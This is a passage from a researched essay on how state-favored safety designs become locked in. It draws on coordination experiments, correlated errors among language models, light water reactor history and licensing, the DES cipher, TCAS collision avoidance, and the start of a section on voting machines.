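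In both games, a player who went for the best outcome alone lost six-sevenths of their pay, from 7 points to 1 in one and from 70 cents to 10 in the other, so the size of that loss does not explain why these large groups did so much worse than Hossain and Morgan's. The difference is in how many others had to move as well. On the platforms, one partner was enough, but in the minimum-effort game a single person who held back spoiled the best outcome for everyone. If a player in a group of 15 is 95% sure that each of the other 14 will choose 7, and their choices are independent, the chance that all 14 do so is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

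In the minimum-effort game, the large groups fell to the lowest effort level regardless of where they started, although the game is often cited as an example of lock-in. In one treatment the experimenters made effort free, and 96% of players chose 7, the highest level, by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84% were back at 1, the lowest level, within five rounds.

History mattered much more in a variant, played mostly in groups of nine, where pay depended on the group's median effort and how close each player was to it. These groups nearly always settled on the first round's median within ten rounds. Players in a group that started at a median of 4 stayed there and earned $1.00 each, although they could all have earned $1.30 at 7. A player who moved up to 7 alone would have earned 55 cents without changing the median. This is the clearest laboratory counterpart to a sector that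 keeps its first safety design because most of its members already use it.

### Ways out, and how far they apply to a regulated sector

Groups stuck in a bad equilibrium often escape if something prompts everyone to move at the same time. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) put groups of four "employees" into a minimum-effort game with a small bonus for coordinating, and the groups typically sank to the lowest effort. Raising the bonus got many of them out. A small increase worked as well as a large one, and effort stayed up after the experimenters reversed it. Restarting the game did not work. Brandts and Cooper think the increase mattered mainly as a signal that everyone else was about to try harder. If they are right, a government might dislodge an old design with a modest temporary subsidy, provided that every hospital knows the others are getting it. There is reason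 to doubt that this would work in a large sector, because the 14 to 16 players went back to 1 when free effort ended, though the two experiments differ in more than group size.

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception. Groups did better when they could exchange messages before playing, even brief statements of their intentions. They also did better when they started small and grew slowly, with newcomers learning the group's history, or when they had more rounds in which to experiment with little to lose. In experiments by Riedl and colleagues, people could choose whom to play with, and large groups reached the best outcome because high performers shut out low performers until they improved. A hospital can't shut out low performers if it has to exchange patients and records with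 every other hospital in its region.

Of these games, the median game is most like a regulated sector in who has to change, since a hospital benefits from using what most others use and cannot change the majority alone. But hospitals can talk to each other, which van Huyck's players could not, and a ministry can order them all to change on the same date. None of these experiments has a player with that power. The nearest equivalent in Devetag and Ortmann's review is an experimenter who recommends the better but riskier choice, which was enough to get players to the efficient outcome in a two-person game. A government could coordinate a change more easily than any laboratory group, but it could also forbid hospitals to leave the existing standard.

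The experiments also leave out accreditation. A participant can switch platforms in the next period, but a hospital may wait months for permission to run a new system, and the hospitals that promised to follow may have changed their minds by then. The stakes were also small. Heggedal and Helland's students earned about 200 kroner for 75 minutes, so a failed attempt to switch cost them very little and hurt nobody. Brandts and Cooper found that raising the bonus worked less well the longer a group had been stuck, even within a single session. A decade of training and equipment would probably have a similar effect.

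The experiments also gave every participant a payoff table that showed which outcome was best. Hospitals choosing between two triage systems have no such table, so they might all agree to move to the more dangerous system.

### One failure or ten at once

When decision-makers adopt the same design, they also share its faults, even if the design is good. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can lower the average quality of decisions even if nothing breaks down and the shared algorithm is more accurate case by case. For example, if every employer ranks applicants with the same program, they all miss a good applicant it underrates. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied rejection by every employer, the worst case for the applicant, which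 they call systemic exclusion. They also proposed that models built from the same components will tend to produce the same outcomes.

For safety, the main difference is how failures cluster. Suppose ten hospitals use AI triage, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. The failures could be independent, or all ten hospitals could run one system that fails everywhere at once.

| In any month | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
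|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more failures | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

If each failure does the same harm whatever happens at the other hospitals, the two arrangements do equal harm on average, and the shared system has more months without any failure. The shared system is worse if the hospitals depend on each other, because neighboring hospitals can take the calls when one triage system fails but not when all ten fail.

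Most real sectors would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from something all ten share, such as a cloud service or a blind spot in the underlying model. The chance that all ten fail is then about one in a thousand. Even a small shared component therefore accounts for nearly all the risk of a sector-wide failure, so that risk depends heavily on whether AI systems from different companies fail independently.

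### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, as Bommasani and colleagues would expect. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

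Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent random rankings would leave out 0.3%, and a single shared model would leave out 75%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful recruiters might have rejected them too.

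Two papers from 2026 also found that models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of three somewhat older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

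Agreement between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole sector would fail, though. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that groups of models can have identical accuracy and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all of them are wrong at once. Chen then counted such shared failures for 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate their pairwise correlations implied. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model, so a few of the 17 may not be real failures.

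Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. People disagree about many of these items, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

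Buying from a different company may therefore add less protection than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two systems fail together as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. When they read judgments about whether claims were true from the internal activity of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. The models were wrong so often that many errors would have overlapped by chance.

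Correlation matters much more when failures are rare. Two hospitals with independent 1% failure rates would fail together 0.01% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36 the formula gives 0.37%, and at 0.26 it gives 0.27%. A second model family would remove about a quarter of the joint failures, but would still leave 27 times as many as if the failures were independent. This assumes that correlations measured on common errors also hold for rare ones, which they may not.

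### The case for sharing one system

Some researchers think the worry about monoculture is exaggerated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow common advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. But that limit applies to total losses, and a health ministry also has to consider whether the losses happen all at once.

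*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be at least as accurate as many separate ones, because it can combine their judgments. In its simulations, a monoculture built from several algorithms did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary monoculture was further behind. The combined system's advantage depends on pooling independent estimates, and current models are less independent than their number suggests. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A shared system might still be safer if it is more reliable or quicker to repair.

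All these measurements come from models answering questions without the safeguards around them. In the triage example, two hospitals could buy different models and both rely on a nurse to approve each "rest at home" verdict. If both models miss an unusual kind of heart attack, both hospitals depend on the nurse to notice it. Two other hospitals could run the same model but check its verdicts differently, one by having a nurse approve them and the other by having a doctor phone every patient over 60. They would get the same wrong verdict but might not make the same mistake with the patient. A ministry that wants to avoid sector-wide failures may therefore gain more from allowing several safety architectures than from requiring several suppliers to build the same one.

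## Light water reactors: a navy's choice that became the world's reactor design

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a state-favored deployer fixing the safety design of a whole industry. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors dominate largely because the US Navy adopted them early for submarines and developed them heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. Cowan also considers light water inferior to other designs, a separate claim that is much harder to prove.

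When uranium atoms split in a reactor, they release neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away. A light water reactor uses ordinary water for both. The British and French gas graphite reactors used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant, while Canada's Candu uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* explains that ordinary water absorbs neutrons, so a light water reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core.

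### A reactor for submarines

Diesel submarines had to surface often to run their engines, whereas a nuclear submarine could stay submerged for months. A small core is a great advantage in a submarine. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the US Navy's reactor project, adopted a proposal from the physicist Alvin Weinberg's team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to use water in the reactor. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, the team suggested it because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, which allows a smaller core, and because navies already knew how to run water systems.

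Physicists had not agreed on which reactor was best, and Cowan notes that some of the comparative studies were unfinished when Rickover chose water. Rickover hedged by also developing a sodium-cooled reactor. The water-cooled prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with a water-cooled reactor in 1955. The sodium-cooled reactor went into the *Seawolf* and proved less reliable.

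Water was therefore a sensible choice for a submarine. But Rickover's reasons had little to do with power stations, which have plenty of room, have to pay for their enriched uranium, and may stand near cities.

The move to civilian power was quick and partly accidental. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and Washington wanted to show that it led in peaceful uses of the atom as well. Rickover, who was working on a larger reactor for an aircraft carrier, proposed a civilian power station as a fallback in case the government shelved the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research, wanted to do more research before building the station, but was overruled. It opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station was far from economic, but it made Westinghouse a supplier of civilian reactors.

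Naval orders gave the builders far more practice than orders from utilities did. By the end of 1960, the US had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. Westinghouse and General Electric, the two main builders, had completed or begun only eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

### How open the choice still was

Engineers in the 1950s could not tell which design would produce the cheapest electricity. One survey of industry studies from 1954 ranked the boiling water reactor, a type of light water reactor, cheapest at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which has no moderator, came next at 6.5, then pressurized water at 6.8, with a sodium-graphite design last at 10.3. The survey's author warned that even the gap between first and last might be within the margin of error.

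Other estimates from the mid-1950s reversed the order, with gas graphite at 4.7 mills and light water at 14.7. Cowan notes that the light water figures assumed fairly small plants, which people expected to be expensive per unit. In 1955, American industry submitted seven proposals for power reactors, each with a different design, and only two were for light water reactors.

In 1957 the trade journal *Nucleonics* printed a debate between two advocates of natural uranium and two of enriched uranium, one of them from Westinghouse. Each side could point to a real station, Calder Hall in Britain for natural uranium and Shippingport for enriched. Neither was a fair test, because Calder Hall's designers had optimized it to make plutonium for bombs and Shippingport was essentially a ship's reactor on land.

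### Subsidies, fixed prices and a bandwagon

In 1958 the United States agreed to support nuclear power stations in Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European countries. France had hoped that Euratom would spread the French gas-graphite reactor, but the American subsidies applied only to reactor types tested in the United States. Although this condition named no design, it helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries, but not France.

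The two companies then subsidized their own reactors by offering "turnkey" contracts, which fixed the price before construction began and left the builder to pay for any overrun. In 1963 General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek station would produce power at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below what the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. AI companies have recently offered governments introductory prices too.

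Cowan describes how Europe and America then convinced each other that light water reactors were good. American utilities saw Europeans giving up their own gas-cooled reactors, and Europeans saw the rush of American orders. Neither had much operating experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The increase in size matters for safety as well as cost, because a bigger reactor gives off more heat after it shuts down, and nobody had yet run the emergency cooling of a plant as large as the ones being ordered.

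France abandoned gas-graphite reactors in 1969. Britain dropped them as the basis of its future program in the late 1970s and later built a reactor at Sizewell derived from Westinghouse's design.

Learning drives lock-in in Arthur's model, but the savings from learning to build light water plants seem too small and too quickly gained to explain on their own why the whole world moved to one design. The subsidies, the fixed prices and the expectations they created probably mattered more. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. If a plant would have cost $100 million at the start, the third would cost about $84 million. A government could have given a rival design most of the same saving by paying for two stations. Other studies that Cowan cites found that operators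 also ran plants more reliably with experience, which takes longer to acquire.

### Britain was earlier and still lost

Britain also had a state-backed head start. Queen Elizabeth II opened Calder Hall in October 1956, more than a year before Shippingport started up. By 1965, according to *Why British nuclear flopped*, Britain had built more nuclear power stations than the United States. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Britain also exported Magnox reactors, the type used at Calder Hall, to Italy and Japan.

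France made the last sale of a gas graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, former officials of the American and French nuclear programs, who judged that by the end of 1975 light water completely dominated the world market and only Candu survived as potential competition.

Cowan's account therefore involves more than the advantage of moving first. The British and French governments also backed a design early, and theirs had supplied a public grid for longer. The Americans had a navy that kept ordering reactors, subsidies that reached foreign buyers, and two large companies prepared to sell below cost. State backing seems to have set the world's design only when it came with enough money to win foreign customers. Canada's government had a more modest result with Candu, keeping its own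 design in use at home and exporting a few reactors.

Britain's next reactor choice is evidence against the view that light water won by luck. In 1965 it chose the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), a hotter and more efficient successor to Magnox, over an American design. The economist John Kay calls this "one of the worst commercial decisions ever made" in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure*. Work on the first AGR station, Dungeness B, began that year, but it didn't supply electricity until 1983. *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (Kay, 2002) argues that for 25 years the right course would have been to write off the money already spent and stop.

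Soft Machines cites Thomas Kelsey's finding that influential government scientists and engineers forced the choice through, while sceptics in separate departments never combined their objections. So a state can also lock itself into a losing design, though in this case the lock-in did not extend to other countries.

### One steel vessel or many tubes

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating its fuel, at first at about 6% of full power, or around 180 megawatts for a large station. If cooling water stops flowing to a light water reactor, this heat can melt the fuel. The metal around the fuel can also react with hot steam to make hydrogen, which may explode. Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where hydrogen also exploded.

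A light water reactor also keeps its core and high-pressure water inside a single steel vessel. Pumps can replace water lost through a broken pipe, but they could not keep the core covered if the vessel burst. Engineers therefore have to show that the vessel will practically never fail. A Candu reactor spreads the pressure over hundreds of tubes, and a tube will usually leak before it breaks, which warns operators. An AGR has a thick concrete vessel that many steel cables hold in compression. Inspectors can check the cables, and the loss of a few does not burst the vessel. The AGR's graphite also absorbs a lot of heat, so its core warms slowly and operators have longer to act.

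| Design | Moderator and coolant | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Water; water | Losing the water also stops the chain reaction | One vessel that must not burst; core heats quickly without cooling |
| AGR | Graphite; carbon dioxide | Slow heating; vessel gives warning | Graphite cracks with age, and nobody can replace it |
| Candu | Heavy water; heavy water | Separate tubes that tend to leak first | Chain reaction speeds up somewhat if the coolant boils |
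| RBMK (Soviet) | Graphite; water | Separate tubes; cheap to build | Chain reaction can run out of control if the coolant boils |

The last row shows the danger of judging a reactor feature by feature. The RBMK reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had pressure tubes and a lot of graphite, both of which count in the rivals' favor above. When water boils in an RBMK, the chain reaction can speed up because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water and the graphite keeps moderating. In a light water reactor, the water is the moderator, so losing it to boiling slows the reaction.

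### Was light water the worse choice?

The accident record is too thin to show whether Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) are safer than light water reactors. Four commercial light water reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima) in roughly 16,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. No AGR has melted down, but the 14 AGRs have only about 550 reactor-years in total. Even if AGRs were as likely to melt down as light water reactors, there would be an 87% chance of no AGR meltdowns so far. Earlier gas-cooled graphite reactors had serious accidents. One of Britain's air-cooled plutonium reactors caught fire at Windscale in 1957, and fuel melted at a French gas graphite station in 1969 and again in 1980.

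The harm from a meltdown also depends heavily on the rest of the plant. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, while Chernobyl had no comparable building.

Cowan's evidence that light water was inferior mostly concerns reliability and cost. He compared how much electricity reactors of each type had produced relative to their capacity up to 1987, and heavy water performed best. He admits that these figures do not control for differences in regulation. When the figures are averaged by country, light water does much better because of Belgium and Sweden, though still not as well as heavy water. He defines the "superior" design as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, which nobody can observe for a design that did not survive.

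He adds that the AGRs had outperformed other reactors on reliability since the mid-1980s. Supporters of the lock-in story can take this as a sign that builders of gas reactors only needed practice, though critics can answer that Britain needed twenty years and a great deal of money to reach that reliability. America's large gas-cooled reactor, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, did worse. Canary Media's *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors* reports that it came online in 1979 and closed after ten years because of repeated malfunctions and steep repair costs. With so few attempts, it is very hard to tell whether a design did badly because it was flawed or because nobody had practiced building it.

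The Soviet Union provides some evidence for light water's merits. It was outside the American market and had no use for American subsidies, yet it built pressurized water reactors for civilian power as well as the RBMK. But its navy also used pressurized water reactors in submarines, so naval use may explain the Soviet choice too.

Bupp and Derian's complaint, as Atomic Insights summarizes it, is that engineers fixed on a single technology too early and scaled it up too fast. It concerns timing more than the choice of design. The evidence for it is better than the evidence that gas or heavy water would have been safer. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, light water looks at worst like second-degree path dependence, meaning that the choice may have been wrong but nobody could have known so in 1955.

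### A slow repair

Light water designs did get safer. The US National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) reported on ten new designs that reactor companies had described to its committee from 1989 on. Three were large, improved versions of existing light water reactors, and these lacked passive emergency cooling, which relies on gravity, natural circulation and stored energy instead of powered pumps. Two mid-sized light water designs had it, as did the helium-cooled and sodium-cooled designs. So by then, companies could include one of the rivals' best safety features in a light water design.

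That was ten years after Three Mile Island, and it was only on paper. One of the two mid-sized designs was Westinghouse's AP-600, and the first reactor based on its larger successor started up in China in 2018. The old stations kept running. Cowan, following the economist Kenneth Arrow, assumes that technologies improve but individual plants do not, which describes reactor safety fairly well. The Fukushima reactors that melted down dated from the 1970s. They lost cooling after a tsunami cut their power, 32 years after Three Mile Island had shown the danger of losing cooling.

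Severe accidents did not send buyers to rival reactor designs. John Lindberg, writing in *Nuclear Engineering International*, finds no push from governments or utilities towards other designs after any of the accidents. He expects that a loss of confidence in light water reactors would more likely end nuclear power altogether. If he is right, a visible failure does little to displace a dominant design, because the public blames the whole technology and the alternatives lose support too. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* (Park, 2012) blames path dependence for keeping engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents, but that claim is too strong, given the passive designs.

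Light water has a mixed record on the safety test. When the navy and the utilities chose it, nobody had established that it was safer than its rivals. The design improved with use, but mostly in new plants, and its best-known weakness remained in old ones for decades.

### Rules written around water

Cowan's history is about markets, but regulation later added another barrier to other designs. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its main licensing rules, known as Part 50, in 1956, before Shippingport opened. Officials then refined them over decades in which nearly every applicant wanted to build a light water reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors, acknowledges that Part 50 was "built around" light water (NRC, 2026). The rules became entrenched after the market had mostly settled on that design.

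A company with another design had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it, such as emergency cooling water for a reactor cooled by helium, and explain how it would achieve the same protection by other means. X-energy's helium-cooled Xe-100 has what the NRC calls a "functional containment", in which several barriers, beginning with coatings around each particle of fuel, hold in radioactive material, rather than one large airtight building. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the developers expect this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for conventional light water reactors. Requiring the usual building and zone would remove much of the reason to buy the design.

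Precedent favored light water reactors even for parts that had little to do with water. The National Research Council quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official who expected the review of digital controls in large light water reactors to set the precedent for all other advanced designs. American utilities also asked for new light water plants that needed no prototype, a condition that a design with few similar reactors in operation could hardly meet.

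Lindberg thinks the problem is worst in countries that copied the American approach, which he describes as highly prescriptive and legalistic. The rules could spread along with the reactors, so a developer could face much the same barrier abroad.

In a 2019 law, Congress told the NRC to write a technology-neutral alternative. The result, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. It sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet, so applicants no longer need exemptions from light water requirements. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 53 is optional and leaves the older licensing routes in place. But Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants who use it must build robust risk models and show that their design meets the goals, while a light water developer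 can still follow rules that already suit its design.

A more open rule is not necessarily a stricter one. The final version of Part 53 leaves out one proposed radiation-protection requirement because the NRC considered its existing standards sufficient (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Part 53 also belongs to a wider effort to speed up licensing. In July the NRC proposed a further 553-page overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

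### The first permits for other designs

On March 4, 2026, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It was the first commercial non-light-water reactor approved in more than 40 years, though the NRC had permitted a few small test reactors of other types since 2023. The US Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the first permit the NRC has issued for a commercial non-light-water reactor; its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had granted the earlier ones. Construction began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

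In November the NRC permitted four Xe-100 reactors at Dow's chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. This was the first American permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

Neither project needed Part 53. TerraPower applied in March 2024 and Dow's subsidiary in March 2025, before the new rule took effect and the NRC began accepting applications under it. The reviews were not especially slow. The staff finished TerraPower's technical review in less than 18 months and kept to an 18-month schedule for the Texas plant, compared with 14 months for a small light water reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. These figures leave out the years developers spend preparing an application for an unfamiliar design, which may be where the old rules burdened them most. But they suggest that a developer with enough money could get through Part 50 if the regulator was willing.

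The federal government provided much of the money. Both projects belong to the Department of Energy's Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which helps pay for the first plants of new designs. After about seventy years of light water reactors, two rival designs needed new subsidies and political pressure on the regulator to get as far as a construction permit, and it took a new law to give later designs their own licensing route.

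By the lock-in test, United States law no longer locks in light water, but light water has kept nearly all of its market. A later entrant can now get a permit for a different safety architecture without matching the old one, but it is less clear whether it can sell such a reactor. Dow has not yet decided to build its plant and expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027. Both plants will also need a separate license before they can operate.

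The pressurized water reactor and the rules around it outlasted the lead of Westinghouse, the design's first seller, by decades. By the time Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, French, Russian, South Korean and Chinese companies were all building reactors of this type.

The United States has created another way for government customers to give a reactor design a head start. If the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized a company's demonstration reactor, a final NRC rule from October 2026 lets the company use that authorization to help show that its commercial version is safe. This could bring new designs to market faster, including ones that don't use water. It also means that the designs a military customer picks first will again reach the civilian regulator with some of the work already done.

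## Four other state-backed safety designs and how they fared

Light water reactors have kept nearly all of their market for about seventy years, but a power station costs billions and runs for decades, so they may be an unusually slow case. Governments have also backed safety designs in technologies that are much cheaper to replace. Four well-documented examples are a cipher, a collision warning system for airliners, a kind of voting machine and the encryption in police radios. Each had a serious fault that somebody knew about before it was introduced or within about a year afterward. Removing the fault took at least fifteen years, and in police radios the work is not finished.

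### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s, American banks and civilian agencies had no encryption they could all use and trust. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited proposals for a common cipher, and IBM submitted one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, gave IBM technical advice. The Bureau adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

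A cipher like DES scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. Critics thought this was too few. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts their complaint that the NSA had cut the key from 128 bits. It also describes two workshops the Bureau held in 1976, one partly about whether the cipher might contain a trapdoor and one about lengthening the key. The Bureau kept the key at 56 bits. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

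The suspicion of a trapdoor arose because the government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. IBM's team had known of the method since 1974 but had kept quiet about it after talks with the NSA. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they built in safeguards against it from the beginning. An attacker using the method needs DES encryptions of more than 10^15 bytes (about a thousand terabytes) of text that the attacker has chosen, so trying every key remained easier in practice.

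So the secret part of the design turned out to be strong, and the weak part was the one that everybody could see.

The government authorized DES for all its unclassified communications, IBM let other companies use its patents for free, and banks adopted the cipher. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* describes DES as still the main cipher in financial services about two decades later. Its publication also gave outside researchers a serious cipher to study, which greatly advanced research on code-breaking.

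In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Diffie and Hellman had predicted roughly such a machine, but at about eighty times the price. The machine ended any argument about whether DES was still safe, but NIST was already looking for a replacement. It had announced the search in January 1997 and called for candidates that September, requiring each design to be unclassified and public.

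*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST narrowed the field to five finalists, then waited for outsiders to attack them before choosing. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, and announced it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in December 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) credits the standard to a joint effort by government, industry and universities.

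Before moving to AES, many users ran DES three times with different keys, which was slow but let them keep much of their equipment. NIST withdrew plain DES in 2005 and accepted the triple version for new encryption until the end of 2023. The lock-in was never complete, because a company could always sell private customers some other cipher. But anyone doing federal work or exchanging data with a bank had to wait until NIST named a successor before switching to another cipher.

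### One collision avoidance logic for every airliner

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Congress decided to require it after a 1986 collision over a Los Angeles suburb killed 82 people. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the requirement has applied since December 1993 to airliners with more than 30 seats. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how soon each will be closest, and if necessary instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry it, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

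MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, developed the logic that picks the instruction, and every manufacturer's unit uses it. This monoculture is deliberate, because separately designed systems on two airliners might both pick "climb".

By the usual estimates, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by about 75% if the other aircraft has only a transponder and by about 95% if both have TCAS. These estimates come mostly from simulated encounters, since real collisions between airliners are too rare to provide enough data, and they assume that most pilots follow the system's instructions.

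On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

TCAS could reverse its instructions in flight, and a reversal might have saved them. But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that version 7.0, then in use, would not reverse while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which is what happens when one crew goes the wrong way. The same fault had contributed to an accident near Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, when two airliners narrowly missed each other.

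EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, had predicted trouble with the reversal logic and begun monitoring for it before Überlingen. Its *SIR Final Report* (2004) cites an estimate from mid-2000, the year Europe began requiring TCAS, that French airspace would see one reversal every two months. By mid-2002, analysts put the chance of a late reversal while the other aircraft flew against its instruction at 4.7 per million flight hours. They later calculated that the risk was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment.

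The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, corrected the procedures in 2003 by making it clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The software took much longer, and engineers did not agree on a corrected standard, version 7.1, until 2008. European law required it only from December 2011. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012) gives deadlines of March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. ICAO's deadlines for the rest of the world were 2014 and 2017. An airliner could therefore legally fly over Europe with the old logic for more than thirteen years after the crash.

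An earlier fault took far less time to correct. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a corrected version of TCAS by December 1994, a year after the system first became compulsory. The FAA then dealt mainly with one country's airlines. By 2002, regulators had to agree on a change to a worldwide fleet. A mistake in the new logic would also have reached every aircraft, so there was good reason to test it at length. Even so, three years passed between the finished standard and the European law, and four more before the last deadline.

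The FAA has developed a successor, ACAS X. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, while ACAS X looks up its instructions in a table that a computer calculated in advance. The computer scored the possible outcomes of a vast number of encounters, with a heavy penalty for a collision and a light one for a needless alarm. Standards bodies approved the airliner version in 2018. It uses the same antennas and displays as TCAS, gives the same kinds of instruction, and has to coordinate with every aircraft that still carries the older system. A new design can therefore replace the decision logic but has to keep the way aircraft communicate with each other.

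### Voting machines without paper

The disputed presidential election of 2000, when Florida officials held punched cards up to the light to guess what voters had meant, discredited punch-card voting. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 authorized nearly $3.9 billion, part of it to replace punch-card and lever machines, and required every polling place to have a machine that disabled voters could use alone. Paperless touchscreens, which recorded votes in their own memory, easily met the accessibility requirement, and several companies sold them, though the act did not require counties to buy paperless machines.

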